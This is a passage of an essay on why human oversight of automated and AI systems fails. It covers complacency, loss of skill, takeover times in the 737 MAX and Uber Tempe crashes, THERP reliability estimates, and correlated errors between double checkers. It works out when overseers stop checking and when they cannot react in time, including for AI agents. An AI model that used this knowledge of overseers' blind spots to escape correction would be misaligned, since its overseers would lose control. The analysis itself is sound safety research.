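
$$p \times h \times L > c$$

Suppose a programmer reviews an AI agent's changes to a program. Each check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and each undetected fault takes 600 minutes to repair. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 1 change in 240 is faulty. If 1 in 100 is faulty, the programmer should check every change, and 2 of the 10 faults in 1,000 changes will get through. If the agent improves until only 1 in 1,000 is faulty, checking 1,000 changes takes 2,000 minutes and saves an average of only 480 minutes of repairs. The programmer should then stop checking, and the one fault will get through. A tenfold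 drop in faults therefore only halves the number that get through.

A rational programmer can therefore miss every fault. Whether this is acceptable depends on whose losses the programmer counts. If an undetected fault also wastes 90 hours of customers' time, the total loss is 6,000 minutes, and checking the same 1,000 changes takes 2,000 minutes but saves 4,800. A programmer who counts only the repair time will stop checking, even though everyone affected would want the checks to continue.

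Looking less carefully at cases that a machine has passed can also be rational. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 cases are failures, and that an automated check flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the harmless cases. It passes 100 failures and 89,100 harmless cases, so only about 0.1% of the cases it passes are failures. This lower base rate can make a sensible overseer much worse at catching the failures that the check missed. In the earlier calculation, an overseer who wanted only to be right as often as possible caught 10% of failures at a base rate of 1%, but less than 1% at a base rate of 0.1%.

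This may partly explain the mammogram readers' results in Chen's study. The test set contained 14 cancers that the tool had missed and only 6 healthy cases that it had correctly left unmarked. Being reassured by the lack of a mark was therefore a mistake in this test, though it would usually be right in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

Rational use of time does not explain everything, however. If Skitka's students had looked at the gauges less to concentrate on the joystick, those with the aid should have kept the target better centred, but they did not do significantly better. The students with the aid also believed it was wrong almost one time in five, and they could have checked it against gauges on the same screen. Moray and Inagaki are still right that the experiment cannot prove complacency in the strict sense, because nobody recorded how often the students looked at the gauges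 or calculated how often they should have.

A person who has stopped checking also stops learning how often the system fails. If an update makes the programmer's agent fail in 1 change in 50, checking becomes worthwhile again, but the programmer may not find out until the faults have done damage. Some checks are therefore worth making to find out whether the failure rate has changed, even when they take more time than they save.

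### Systems that decide as well as inform

How well people cope when an aid fails also depends on how much it does for them, which researchers call the degree of automation. This rises as a machine goes from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A satnav, for example, can show where the traffic is, recommend a route or, in a self-driving car, follow the route itself.

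Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on this question in a 2014 meta-analysis. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned properly, but they performed worse when it failed. They also understood the situation less well, which slows people down when they have to take over. The harm was most likely when a system selected actions as well as analysing information.

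A plausible reason is that a person can accept a finished recommendation without forming a view of the situation, whereas someone who must choose the action has to form one and can notice when the machine's information does not fit it. AI agents go further by also carrying out the actions they choose. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on experienced developers who assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time, but neither will reveal an action that departs from the plan or a fault that the tests do not cover.

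### Loss of skill

An overseer who is willing to check may no longer be able to do it well. Bainbridge warned that unused skills fade, and a recent study of colonoscopy suggests that this might happen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

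The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling already. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found an association, but causes they did not measure could explain it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit they could perhaps reverse. Sánchez found no other study that tested the effect directly in doctors.

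Even if the whole fall was real, the tool could still be worth using. In two randomised trials, similar tools raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If detection rises by 9 points when the tool is on and falls by 6 when it is off, a hospital finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses the tool in more than 40% of procedures. But this calculation assumes that the tool works. When it misses something, the doctor has to notice using the skill that may be declining.

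Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents risk the same decline, although much of their evidence on agents comes from self-reports and early studies. They also point out that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would not detect this, because a programmer who has always worked with an agent has no earlier performance to compare.

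## Can a supervisor take over in time?

An overseer can notice a failure and still respond too late. People who have been watching a system usually handle its failures more slowly and less well than people who have been operating it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

To take over, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do and then do it. A driver who has been steering for an hour already knows how fast the car is going and what the lorry ahead has been doing, but one who has been reading while the car steered has to find this out first. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An overseer who takes over without it may have to act in an unfamiliar situation with very little time.

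An overseer has to complete all four steps before the emergency ends. If the emergency lasts ten seconds and the overseer needs eight to understand it, two seconds are left to decide and act.

### How long do drivers need?

Many measurements of takeover time come from research on cars that drive themselves in some conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

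Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over from automated driving, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 520 cases from 129 studies. Averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers who had been using a handheld device or doing another visual task were slower. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

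These figures are group averages, and some people are much slower. In their 2020 presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, stress that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The distribution also has a long tail of slow responses, so a car that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

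In another experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Suppose their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for data with a long upper tail.

| Time the car allows | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the average) | 42% |
| 8 seconds | 4% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |
| 14 seconds | 0.1% |

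The last two rows depend heavily on the assumed distribution, because an experiment of ordinary size contains few very slow drivers. The table also counts only the time to the first input, after which the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre.

According to Liang and colleagues, drivers who have very little time to take over respond quickly but tend to overreact. With more time, they respond later and drive better. Beyond some point, extra time adds little safety, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, so that a driver who is reading would get an earlier request than one who is watching the road. But drivers would be in most danger when the car wrongly predicted that they would be quick. The approach also works only for problems that the car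 can detect in advance, such as the end of a mapped route.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers also have to make assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond. Boeing's assumptions for the 737 MAX proved badly wrong in the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing added it because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, which is roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In both crashes that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

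The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would

- readily recognise the unwanted movement and be able to counter it with the normal controls;
- need no exceptional skill or strength to do so;
- act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column;
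- follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The NTSB report gives no figure for "immediately". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* says Boeing assumed four seconds, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. An international review that the committee cites found no studies supporting the guidance.

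Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings it would have caused. They could concentrate on one problem, much like the people in Parasuraman's experiment who caught failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

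The Lion Air crew had several problems at once. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. The captain's instruments also showed a different speed and altitude from the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. Boeing had designed MCAS to stop when the pilots used the switches, but to start again after five seconds if the sensor reading stayed high. It activated more than 20 times over the last six minutes of the flight, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few activations.

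The Lion Air pilots responded repeatedly, but they apparently didn't work out that they should use a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. After several activations, they used the cutout switches and landed safely, but they had a third pilot in a spare seat who recognised the problem, according to the House committee.

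The Ethiopian crew understood enough to choose the right procedure and use the cutout switches, but the nose was already too far down for them to carry it out. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes how the force of the air made it hard to turn the wheel that adjusts the stabiliser by hand. The crew reconnected the motor to try to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again.

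The NTSB said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, but it found that they responded differently on all three flights and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Some people blamed the pilots, and the flight that landed safely shows that recovery was possible. But the captains of the other two flights each had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience with the type is not an obvious explanation.

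Boeing also had evidence that some pilots would react slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one pilot reacted to an unwanted stabiliser movement in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and rated the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The test involved a tightening turn, so its ten-second limit does not apply directly to the accident flights. But Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that the FAA received it.

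Boeing's optimistic assumption that pilots would respond promptly also affected the design. It led Boeing to rate unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". According to the House committee, that rating was too low to require a safeguard such as a second sensor, so Boeing could rely on one.

Even very reliable crews would not have been enough to prevent more crashes. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded that 99 of 100 crews could respond successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The FAA still projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if Boeing left the problem uncorrected. If 1 crew in 100 failed and every failure were fatal, 15 accidents would imply about 1,500 false activations.

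Boeing later changed MCAS in three ways before the aircraft returned to service.

| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Effect on the pilots' task |
|---|---|---|
| Used one sensor | Compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree | Pilots do not have to counter MCAS when one sensor fails |
| Could activate repeatedly | Activates once per event | Pilots do not have to keep countering it |
| Could move the stabiliser too far for the control column to overcome | Has limited authority, so pilots can still control the nose with the column | A slow response is less likely to be fatal |

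Comparing the sensors would have mattered most in the two crashes. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so MCAS would have stayed off and the pilots would not have had to respond to it quickly. The other two changes give pilots more time if MCAS activates wrongly for another reason. In simulator tests after the Lion Air crash, investigators found that the column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot didn't respond. Even with all three changes, a faulty sensor can still set off other warnings that pilots have to deal with.

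### The crash in Tempe

The pilots of the 737 MAX knew at once that something was wrong, but the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe in 2018 noticed only about a second before the car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

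| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and did not predict a collision | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
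| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before any braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown | Had not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator steered | Began to steer left |
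| 0 | Hit the pedestrian at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it treated her as a new object. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in Zhang's meta-analysis. That was too late to help even an attentive operator, who would have had to spot the danger unaided.

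The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. An operator who first saw her when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. The average takeover time is longer, at 2.72 seconds, but an operator who was watching the road with a foot over the brake, as Uber required, should be faster than someone absorbed in another task.

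The operator streamed a television show throughout the trip and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her task was the kind of predictable, reliable work in which people stop checking, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

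Uber had meanwhile weakened several other safeguards:

- **Volvo's emergency braking.** The car, a Volvo, came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.
- **Uber's own emergency braking.** Uber delayed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system did not brake hard to make the crash less severe.
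- **The second operator.** About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet.
- **Checks on the operators.** A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Even these infrequent checks had identified 18 operators who broke the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

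Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on and no response from the driver. The car began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. But an independent test on a closed course found that the standard car would have avoided a similar collision or slowed substantially.

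The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

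The operator was at fault for watching television. But replacing her would not have fixed the system, since other operators had also used their phones and the NTSB wrote, about monitoring automation, that "humans are very poor at this task." After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds.

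### Designing for a slow responder

Nuclear engineers have long allowed for slow responses in their safety analyses. Under the 30-minute rule, which several countries use, they don't count on operators to act in the first half-hour of an accident, so automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe until then. The American standard ANS-58.8 is more detailed and sets minimum times that designers must allow for operators' safety-related actions. If an accident would leave less time than that, designers have to automate the response, though operators may still act sooner.

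The same reasoning applies to any system with an overseer. Let $T_{\text{available}}$ be the time from the first sign that the overseer can perceive to the last moment at which an intervention still works. Let $T_{\text{slow}}$ be the time that a slow responder needs to notice, understand, decide and act. The margin is

$$M = T_{\text{available}} - T_{\text{slow}}$$

If $M$ is negative, the system needs an automatic safe response.

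The fewer late responses an organisation can accept, the slower the responder it has to plan for. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 1,000 takeover requests a year and its owner can accept one late response. The owner then has to allow enough time for 99.9% of drivers to respond. For the older drivers in the earlier calculation, that was 14 seconds, more than three times their average. If the cars can give only 8 seconds' warning, the average driver has almost 4 seconds to spare, but a driver who needs 14 seconds would be 6 seconds late. About 44 of the 1,000 responses would come too late.

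A positive margin shows only that the overseer has enough time, not that the overseer will notice the problem or choose the right action.

In Tempe, the alert left too little time for anyone to respond, so the car needed to brake by itself. Driver-assistance systems now common in ordinary cars raise a similar problem, because the driver has to watch the road constantly and may get no warning when the system makes a mistake. The NTSB had already cited inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes involving such systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

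Remote supervision probably leaves even less time to spare. Someone who supervises ten driverless cars from an office first has to work out which car needs help and what is around it, and the video arrives with a delay. They can help a car that has already stopped, but are unlikely to prevent an imminent crash.

A driverless car therefore needs to reach a safe state, which regulators call a "minimal risk condition", without human help. Seventeen days before the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor ordered companies that tested cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the cars could do this, for example by stopping completely after a failure. Arizona had no process for checking these statements, and companies that kept a person in the car did not have to make one. Uber therefore never had to show that its car could stop safely if the operator failed to respond. Even if the requirement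 had applied to Uber, it might not have prevented the crash, because it covered failures of the driving system, and Uber's system did not report any.

The rule also applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent can delete a folder in one second while a programmer watches its log. The programmer cannot read the log entry, understand it and press stop in that time, so watching the log cannot prevent the deletion. The agent's tools would have to block the command, wait for approval or make the deletion reversible.

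Automatic responses can also be wrong. Uber delayed its emergency braking because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. After the company removed the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Designers therefore have to compare the harm from needless automatic responses with the harm from late human ones.

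### When stopping is not safe

The rule is easiest to apply when the system has an obvious safe state. A test car on a quiet street can usually brake to a stop. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave some records in both and others in neither.

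In such cases, designers may be able to give the overseer more time. They can make the system work more slowly or warn earlier, although very early warnings may look like false alarms. They can also limit how much harm the system does before anyone responds, as Boeing did when it restricted MCAS to one activation and reduced its authority. The agent could move 100 records at a time and check each batch before starting the next, so it would always have a recent point where it could safely stop.

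Sometimes none of this is enough, because the system has to act quickly, a wrong action would do serious harm, and stopping would be just as dangerous. Adding an overseer then provides little protection. Bainbridge advised against building plants in this position.

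## How much protection do one checker and a second checker give?

Even a checker with plenty of time will miss some failures, so organisations often add a second checker. If each misses 1 failure in 10 and their mistakes are independent, only 1 failure in 100 gets past both. But two people with the same training who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things. The value of the second checker therefore depends on how often both miss the same failure, as well as on how often each misses one.

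Nuclear engineers have tried to quantify the protection that one checker and a second checker give. Human reliability analysis is a group of methods for estimating how likely a person is to fail at a given task, so that a safety analysis can include operators' mistakes as well as broken pumps and stuck valves.

### Estimating how often one person fails

The best-known of these methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The final edition followed in 1983.

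An analyst who uses THERP visits the plant and breaks the job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch. The handbook's tables give a nominal error probability for each step, an estimate for an experienced operator in normal conditions. The analyst then adjusts this estimate to fit the actual conditions.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, work through an example in which operators respond to a leak of reactor coolant. An operator has a 0.3% chance of picking the wrong switch from a row of switches that differ only in their labels, but a 0.1% chance if the switches are grouped by function. To account for stress in an emergency, the analyst doubles the error probability for simple step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five for tasks in which the operator has to keep track of several things. THERP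 has a separate model for working out what has gone wrong, in which the chance of failure depends on the time since the first clear sign of trouble.

The analyst combines the steps in an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each step. In one part of the example, the operator reads the pressure from a chart and the temperature from a digital display, then looks up both on a graph.

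| Error | Normal conditions | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the pressure chart | 0.6% | 3% |
| Misreads the temperature display | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Misreads the graph | 1% | 5% |
| Makes at least one of these errors | 1.7% | 8.3% |

The last row comes from multiplying the probabilities that each step goes right. In an emergency, that is 0.97 × 0.995 × 0.95, or 91.7%, which leaves an 8.3% chance of at least one error.

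The analyst also allows for recovery, the chance that somebody catches an error before it does harm. Swain and Guttmann estimated how many errors a person would miss when checking someone else's work.

| Kind of check | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
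| Hands-on check in which the checker takes a measurement | 1% |

These figures are informed guesses, because Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worse when defects were rare, as Wolfe's volunteers did decades later. For the routine check with a checklist, the handbook gives a range of 5% to 50% around its estimate of 10%.

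The figures also assume that somebody actually does the check. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up how tight a bolt should be and then watch the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the value. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of a badly tightened bolt by a factor of ten.

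### How well do the estimates match real crews?

Estimates like these were largely untested against operators' performance until NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Thirteen teams of analysts used a range of methods to predict how often crews would fail at various emergency tasks. Fourteen crews of licensed operators attempted the tasks in a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway, and the experimenters analysed the crews' performance without knowing the predictions.

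Many of the teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In one scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak also failed. Seven of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator as required. A team that used THERP and a simplified version of it had put the chance of failure at 2%. Another team had put the chance of failure at 2.5% for a task that every crew failed. Both teams had assumed that crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they opened the right emergency procedure, but the crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they followed it.

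The analysts also disagreed with one another. Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the remaining estimates differed by up to a factor of 100 in the scenarios with a burst tube, and by a factor of ten or slightly more in those with a loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators turn into steam. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. But taken together, the estimates put the four hardest burst-tube tasks in the right order.

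With so few crews, the study could show whether the estimated failure rates for hard tasks were too low, but it could hardly test the estimates for easy ones. If none of 14 crews fails a task, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from 0.01% to 13%.

In a follow-up at an American plant, at least two teams used each method. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) found in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* that the estimates of nine teams agreed better than those in the earlier study, perhaps because the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. But teams that used the same method sometimes reached similar numbers for different reasons. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce the errors, because the reasons determine what to change.

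Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities were good enough to compare designs and procedures within a plant and to make rough comparisons between plants. The simulator results support those uses, but not a safety case that holds only if an overseer misses exactly 1 failure in 100.

### When both checkers miss the same failure

Dependence is the degree to which one checker's error on a case makes another checker's error on the same case more likely. THERP defines five levels of dependence. In the table, $N$ is the second checker's basic error probability, the chance of missing a failure when the first checker's result has no influence. The last two columns show how many of 10,000 failures would get past two equally good checkers.

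| Dependence | Chance that the second checker fails if the first has failed | Both miss, if $N$ = 0.01 | Both miss, if $N$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 1 | 100 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 6 | 145 |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 15 | 229 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 50 | 550 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two independent checkers who each miss 1 failure in 100 together let through 1 in 10,000. With high dependence between them, they let through about 50 in 10,000, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence underestimates the missed failures by a factor of about 50.

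Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = a + (1-a)N$$

Here $a$ is the degree of dependence, which is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. One way to read the formula is that the second checker repeats the first one's failure in a fraction $a$ of cases and judges the rest independently.

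A more skilled second checker may therefore add very little protection. If dependence is high and the second checker's basic error probability is 10%, the second checker will miss 55% of the failures that the first missed. Training that cuts the basic error probability to 1% reduces this only to 50.5%. Cutting dependence from high to low, with no extra training, reduces it to 14.5%. The same applies if the second checker is an automated classifier, whose value depends on how often it misses the same failures as the overseer.

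Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence between people who check the same routine work one after another, and giving no credit for a third checker. They argue that later checkers do not expect to find anything and may see the job as make-work. They cite an experiment in an electronics plant in which the first inspection found 45% of defects and each of the next two found about 15% more, about 75% in total. Three independent inspections that each caught 45% would have found 83%. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. These inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so routine checks may well do worse.

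The values of $a$ have a weak basis. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical reason for them, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years even though the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from student operators' errors on a simplified reactor simulator. Dependence ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, but each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which a student failed at both actions. The table includes only pairs with at least one such case, which pushes the estimates up. The same person also performed both actions in each pair, so the results provide little evidence about how two people influence each other.

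The Halden study found a case in which THERP's formulas were too pessimistic. In a difficult loss-of-feedwater scenario, seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Most of the analysts expected this failure to make a later one more likely, but all seven crews started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. The situation had changed by then, and they had new information. In a newer model from 2021, NRC has analysts work out how a failure changes the context of later actions, as well as what those actions have in common.

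A second checker is likely to add more protection when they have evidence that the first checker lacked, such as a separate measurement, a different display or a look at the result after the action has begun to take effect.

### Votes and vetoes

With three or more checkers, an organisation can let the majority decide. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine out of parts that sometimes fail, by running several copies and taking a majority vote. Suppose that five voters are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

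$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or about 0.9%. With seven voters it is about 0.3%.

Many safety checks instead let any one checker veto an action. Suppose equally good, fully independent colleagues join the overseer from the earlier example, who stops 90% of 100 dangerous actions and 10% of 99,900 harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
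|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10 | 9,990 |
| Two overseers, each with a veto | 1 | 18,981 |
| Three overseers who vote | 3 | 2,797 |

The veto prevents more misses, but it nearly doubles the needless stops. Voting reduces both kinds of error, but it takes a third person's time.

Neither arrangement helps with a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose each of the five voters is still wrong 10% of the time, but 2% of cases mislead all of them. The majority is then wrong about 2.5% of the time instead of 0.9%, and adding more voters cannot bring that below 2%.

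Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied von Neumann's idea to AI in a 2016 essay, *Reliability amplification*. He aimed to combine several runs of an AI system that occasionally fails into a system that fails much less often and can therefore oversee the training of a more capable one. But copies of the same model share the same training, so a question that misleads one copy may well mislead them all.

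### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, often requiring two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. These checks vary in quality. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the practice, calls a check "primed" when the second nurse already knows the answer and confirms it, much like the inspector who asked the assembler for the right value.

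*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The error rate was 29% lower with double checks, but it would have been 90% lower if the second checker had caught 90% of the remaining errors. At these rates, nurses have to double-check about 1,200 medicines to prevent one error. The study's researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically.

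Other hospital studies leave the question open. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched from double to single checks for several kinds of medicine and saw no significant change in reported errors. But staff reported only five errors in the months before the switch and four errors after it, far too few to reveal a difference. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

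Two later studies help explain the weak results. Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), watched nurses give medicines to children in an Australian hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but only about 1% of these were independent. Primed checks were no better than single ones. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted errors for nurses to find in a small simulation, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*. All the pairs noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of nurses working alone. Only 33% of pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of single nurses. A second nurse can help, but pairs still miss many errors that take a calculation to find.

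### Two readers for each mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles any disagreement. Taylor and Potts (2008) combined the evidence in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*. Compared with a single reader, this arrangement raised the odds of finding a cancer by 2% to 15% and slightly reduced the number of women called back for more tests.

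The gain from a second reader is much smaller than it would be if the two readers' errors were independent. If each reader misses 30% of cancers, as the radiologists in Boston did, two independent readers would together find 91% instead of 70%, which is 30% more. Some cancers are probably hard for everyone to see, and the readers may also overrule the one who was right when they discuss a case.

Position in the batch does not seem to explain why two radiologists miss the same cancers. Fatigue could have had this effect, because readers who go through a batch in the same order both reach the last mammograms when they have been reading for longest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this in a British trial with almost 1.2 million women, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (2016). Readers found cancer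 in 0.88% of women when the second reader worked through the batch in reverse and in 0.87% when both used the same order, which is no real difference.

An AI system might miss different cancers from those a radiologist misses, and so make a better second reader than another radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, a study of 55,581 women whose mammograms were all read by two radiologists and by AI. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, while the two radiologists found 250. All three found 269, only eight more than one radiologist with AI. The successful Swedish trial described earlier used both AI and second radiologists, with AI sending the mammograms it rated riskiest to two radiologists and most of the others to one.

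It probably matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In Chen's eye-tracking study, readers missed 29% of the cancers the tool had missed when they couldn't see its marks, and 61% when they could. In THERP's formula, this increase corresponds to $a$ = 0.45, close to "high" dependence. This is a rough figure from a small study, but it suggests that showing people the machine's answer first can remove much of the benefit of having two checkers. Having radiologists record a judgement before they see the marks would avoid this, although it may take longer.

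### People combined with AI

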